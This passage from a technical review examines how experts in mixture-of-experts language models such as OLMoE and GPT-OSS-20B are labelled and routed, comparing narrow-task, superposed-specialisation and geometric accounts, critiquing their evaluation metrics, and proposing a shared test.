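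In a further test on new text, the researchers took 30 labelled OLMoE experts and had a language model write 20 prompts for each from its label alone. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should act, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert came first or at least in the top eight. When a prompt was written for a different expert, the gate left the labelled expert unselected 80% of the time.

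The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. OLMoE's gate selects 8 of 64 experts, so an expert chosen at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The labelled experts were therefore selected slightly more often on unrelated prompts than a random expert would be. Ranking in the top eight is also easy for a selected expert, because unselected experts contribute nothing and any selected expert that raises the target word at all will rank above them.

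Even so, the results on matching prompts are good evidence for the labels, since a random expert would be selected only one time in eight. They show that a label can predict where an expert will be selected in text the labelling model was not given. But the prompts cover only the situations described in the label. An expert with five unrelated roles could pass this test even if its label described only one.

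### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that text contains far more fine-grained patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. These patterns could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or unrelated. The researchers call the second possibility the superposed specialisation hypothesis. They expect it to hold for the same reason that superposition occurs among neurons, and because small-batch balancing spreads each subject over many experts.

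To test it, they used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states of OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B into features that people can often interpret. They then estimated how much each feature helps an expert to be selected. Write sᵢ for the gate's score for expert i, and τᵢ for the score it has to beat, which is the k-th highest among the other experts. The margin is

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

and the gate selects the expert when the margin is positive. For every active feature, the researchers estimated how far the margin would fall if they removed that feature. They preferred features that raised the margin more on tokens sent to the expert than on other tokens, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

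A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The researchers then counted how many clusters contained an expert's 20 best features. If each expert had one coherent role, they expected the answer to be 1. If the features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, the expected number would be

50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] ≈ 16.6

The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more alike than randomly selected features, but they cover many different meanings.

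Both reference values are rough. An expert for medicine could easily have features in several of the 50 clusters, so a coherent role need not give a count of 1. The random value would be lower if the clusters differed in size. It would be 14.4 if ten of them held 60% of the features. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a better baseline.

The count also treats all 20 features as equally important, so an expert that received 90% of its tokens because of one feature could still score 11. Assigning each feature to only one expert may raise the count, since experts that share a subject have to divide its features between them. These points are again inferences from the method, and they make 11 an uncertain estimate of how many roles an expert has. But the error would have to be large if an expert with 11 clusters really had only one role.

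Lasy and colleagues also turned the features into descriptions with a method they call RouterInterp. For each of an expert's 45 best features, they gave a language model passages in which the feature is active, some where the gate selects the expert and some where it does not. The model then wrote one description covering all the features. The description of an expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS mentions bruises and other injuries, electronic components, the endings of brand names, and technical writing, including punctuation in code and legal citations.

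A second language model used these descriptions to predict whether the gate had selected the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 on GPT-OSS, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. The scoring model agreed with human judges on 86% of 150 examples, while the human judges agreed with each other on 81%.

The improvement over token lists is good evidence that the descriptions capture something about context. But a score of 0.49 is far from a full account of the gate's choices, and part of it may come from broad entries such as "technical writing", which match a lot of text. Longer descriptions also brought diminishing returns, since raising the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only about 0.03 to its score.

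### Why the scores are so far apart

Short labels score above 0.8 and long descriptions score 0.49 or 0.60, but the two papers used very different tests, so these scores don't establish that short labels work better.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the description covers | What the expert does when its output is largest | When the gate selects the expert |
| Length | 3 to 12 words | A paragraph, if needed |
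| Positive examples | Ten of the expert's 40 strongest passages | 15 passages with at least one token sent to the expert |
| Negative examples | 10 | 85 |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The proportion of positive examples alone can greatly affect the F1 score. Suppose a description leads the scorer to accept 80% of the positive examples and, wrongly, 20% of the negative ones. With ten of each, it accepts eight positives and two negatives, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, for an F1 of 0.55. The same description could therefore produce scores typical of either paper.

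Lasy and colleagues also evaluated the other paper's labelling method with their own test, which is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Labels from the strongest passages | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |

On OLMoE, the short labels did worse than token lists, and 19% of them scored zero because they were too narrow. This result shows that a label based on an expert's strongest contributions poorly predicts when the gate will select it, though the label may still correctly describe what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues found that the bracket-closing expert receives nearly the same mixture of tokens as the rest of its layer, so even a correct label for its output would predict the gate's choices badly. The scorer in the new test was also stricter because its instructions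 included a warning against false positives.

Small choices of this kind affect labelling research in general. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, attributes most of the variation in the labels' scores to how researchers set up the labelling process.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a trade-off in labelling features that also applies to experts. A label based only on a feature's strongest examples is often concise and fits those examples well, but it doesn't cover the rest of the feature's activity. Using examples from the whole range can produce a label too vague to mean anything.

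An expert's strongest examples can be a tiny part of its work. An average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens that Herbst and colleagues searched, but its label and the label's score both come from 40 short passages. If 2% of an expert's tokens were in LaTeX and its output were five times as large on those tokens as on any others, all 40 passages would probably be LaTeX, and a label about LaTeX could score 1.0. Yet LaTeX would account for only about 9% of the expert's total output, measured by length, and the label would not describe the other 91%.

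This example is hypothetical, but the paper's own cases show that a label can score well and still be wrong. The labelling model described one OLMoE expert as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and the label scored 0.88. When the researchers examined the expert more closely, they concluded that it detects recurring letter patterns inside names and transliterated words. One of its strong examples is GuruFocus.com, the name of a finance website. Both descriptions fit most of the top passages, so the score could not be used to tell which was correct.

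Labels can also be too narrow even for the strongest passages. The labelling model described one expert as predicting verbs of achievement, based on words such as "defeat" and "prevail" in the expert's examples. But the expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "call" and "pull". The label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18.

Some of the paper's evidence covers ordinary inputs. Its score for functional specialisation, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, uses the tokens an expert promotes across a million tokens of text, not just in its strongest passages. With the finest clusters, the bracket-closing expert scored 0.35 for the tokens it promotes and 0.07 for those it receives. A score of 0.35 would result if about 55% of the tokens the expert promoted belonged to clusters that other experts never promoted, and the rest matched the layer's average. Other combinations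 could give the same score, but this one suggests that the expert's unusual behaviour extends beyond a few extreme passages.

However, a high score does not show that this behaviour is a single role. An expert that promoted closing brackets in one context, disease names in another and cricket terms in a third could score just as highly. High functional specialisation is therefore compatible with both the narrow-task account and the superposed one.

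### Routing as geometry

Wang and colleagues explain the gate's choices without assigning roles to experts at all. Most gates in language models are linear, so the gate's scores for a hidden state h are Ph, where P is a table of learned weights. For two hidden states h and h′, the scores differ by P(h − h′). The size of this difference cannot exceed a limit:

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h − h′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h − h′)‖

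Π keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the gate can stretch a vector in the directions Π keeps. If that factor is 2 and two states differ by 0.1 in those directions, their scores differ by at most 0.2, plus a remainder that the researchers expect to be small.

In the middle layers of five models, pairs of tokens with similar hidden states also had similar gate scores. Pairs with distant hidden states had either similar or different scores, so the points on each plot filled a triangle.

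The paper's summary calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The bound supports only sufficiency. If similarity were necessary, tokens with different hidden states would never use similar experts, but the wide side of the triangle contains many pairs that do. The algebra leads to the same conclusion, because OLMoE's gates turn a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so a state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing the scores. The paper itself acknowledges that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts.

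A weaker claim does hold, namely that two tokens in a given layer can go to different experts only if their hidden states differ. But this is true of any gate whose choices depend only on the hidden state, whether or not the gate is linear.

Even sufficiency has limits, because the bound applies to the scores and not to the final selection. If the eighth and ninth experts score 1.00 and 0.99, a very small change can swap them. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

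Their result on load balancing uses a simplified model in which every hidden state in a batch is a shared part μ plus an individual part that averages to zero. When the scores are small, the average weight of expert i is approximately

1/N + (1/N)[(Pμ)ᵢ − mean of Pμ]

where N is the number of experts. These averages are equal only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount to every score does not change which experts the gate selects, so a perfectly balanced gate ignores whatever the batch has in common. In a small batch of code, that includes the features that mark the text as code. In a large mixed batch, the same features vary between tokens, so the gate can still use them. This is a plausible explanation of the small-batch experiments.

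GPT-OSS, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the shared direction in its deeper layers, while two models trained without such a loss do not. This suggests that the balancing loss causes the suppression, but the other two models were also trained with a different optimiser, which may explain the difference instead.

### Patterns that are hard to read

Wang and colleagues also give examples in which the gate's choices seem impossible to interpret. In one, they ran three mixtures on solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems written by 60 models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. These sets overlapped by about 60% when different models solved the same problem, no more than when they solved different problems. The overlap was much higher when the same model solved one problem repeatedly.

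The result is still compatible with experts having roles that can be described in words. All the texts are competition mathematics, so experts for algebraic notation or logical connectives would be useful in every one. Models also differ in how they word and lay out text, and the experts may respond to those differences.

The 60% figure is also hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contained three quarters of a layer's experts would overlap by 60%, while two that each contained half would overlap by 33%.

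In another example, GPT-OSS used almost the same experts in its later layers to process a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on one unrelated paragraph, raised the model's prediction loss by less than 10% on several kinds of prompt. But once the model began generating its answer, expert use diverged and the missing experts mattered much more.

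Wang and colleagues suspect that this convergence comes from the fixed format in which GPT-OSS begins its replies. The late hidden states may already reflect the coming reply, which starts in much the same way whatever the prompt. Removing the formatting that marks a conversation weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5 showed no comparable effect. If this explanation is right, the late experts' role is quite easy to state, but it concerns the model's output rather than the subject of the prompt. This is a strong reason not to label late experts from prompts alone.

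The geometric account is also compatible with experts that divide inputs by meaning, because the positions of hidden states can encode meaning. It explains why similar states share experts, but not what makes the states similar. If the late layers of an image classifier place pictures of dogs close together, a gate that follows geometry will tend to send them to the same experts. A Vision Transformer also makes location part of the geometry from the start by adding a position vector to each patch. In Wang and colleagues' own text data, mathematical and general web passages had less similar hidden states than passages from the same collection, and they used less similar experts.

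A gate can use only part of the information in a hidden state. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* splits each hidden state into a part that can affect the gate's scores and a part that cannot. In six language models, information about language, token identity and position in the text was mostly in the part that cannot affect the scores. The difference was largest in the middle layers and smallest in the first and last. So a hidden state can encode location without the gate dividing inputs by location.

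The sizes of the two parts probably explain some of this difference. In OLMoE, the readable part has at most 64 dimensions and the unreadable part at least 1,984, so the unreadable part has more room for almost any kind of information. Comparing the readable part with a random part of the same size would show whether gates exclude these features more than size alone would explain.

The same paper proposes labelling a token's path, meaning the sequence of top-ranked experts it passes through. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS, tokens with the same path often had related meanings, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. But nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths. Even if each path had a clear meaning, a list of them would be too long for anyone to read, unlike a list of 1,024 experts.

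### The remaining disagreement

Much of the conflict comes from treating three questions as one. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert adds when its output is large, Lasy and colleagues describe which inputs lead the gate to select it, and Wang and colleagues explain why similar inputs lead to similar selections. An expert could receive unrelated inputs and do the same thing to all of them. The role-playing expert comes close to this because its usual inputs are words found in every kind of text. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs with similar content or inputs that need similar processing.

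The two accounts still disagree about whether one short description covers most of what an expert contributes on ordinary text. The narrow-task account implies that it usually does, while the superposed account implies that it would leave out most of the expert's work. Neither paper has measured this. The short labels come from extreme examples and have no room to list several roles, and the RouterInterp scores concern only which experts the gate selects.

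A shared test could use layer 15 of OLMoE, whose experts both papers have labelled. It is the model's last layer, counting from zero, and Engmann and colleagues found that removing experts there does measurable harm. The researchers would draw new tokens at random from all those the gate sends to an expert, and report results separately for weak and strong contributions, much as *DECODE* (2026) samples sparse autoencoder features from four levels of activity. Each labelling method would have to give an expert a single short role, then lists of two, five and ten roles.

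The next test would remove the expert, keep the gate's other choices fixed, rescale the remaining weights, and record the increase in loss on each token. The main result would be the share of the total increase that falls on tokens matching the description. If one role accounted for 80% of the increase in most experts, the narrow-task account would be right about this layer. The superposed account would be right if one role accounted for 15% and the share kept rising as the list grew to ten roles.

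A vague description such as "English text" would cover nearly everything, so the test also has to check that a description fits one expert better than others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reports that 101 of 722 features labelled by hand by specialists had the same label, "plural nouns". McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish text that activates one feature from text that activates only a similar one. For experts, the negative examples would be tokens that the gate sends to the most similar other experts in the layer.

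As a further control for the geometric account, the researchers could replace the gate's learned weights with random ones and label the groups of tokens that the random gate selects. McCann cites findings that automatic labels score about as well for autoencoders trained on untrained networks as for those trained on trained networks, so labels for the random gate's groups might score higher than expected. If these groups were as easy to describe as those of the real experts, the descriptions would reflect how the hidden states are arranged and would not be evidence that the gate had learned a readable division of labour.
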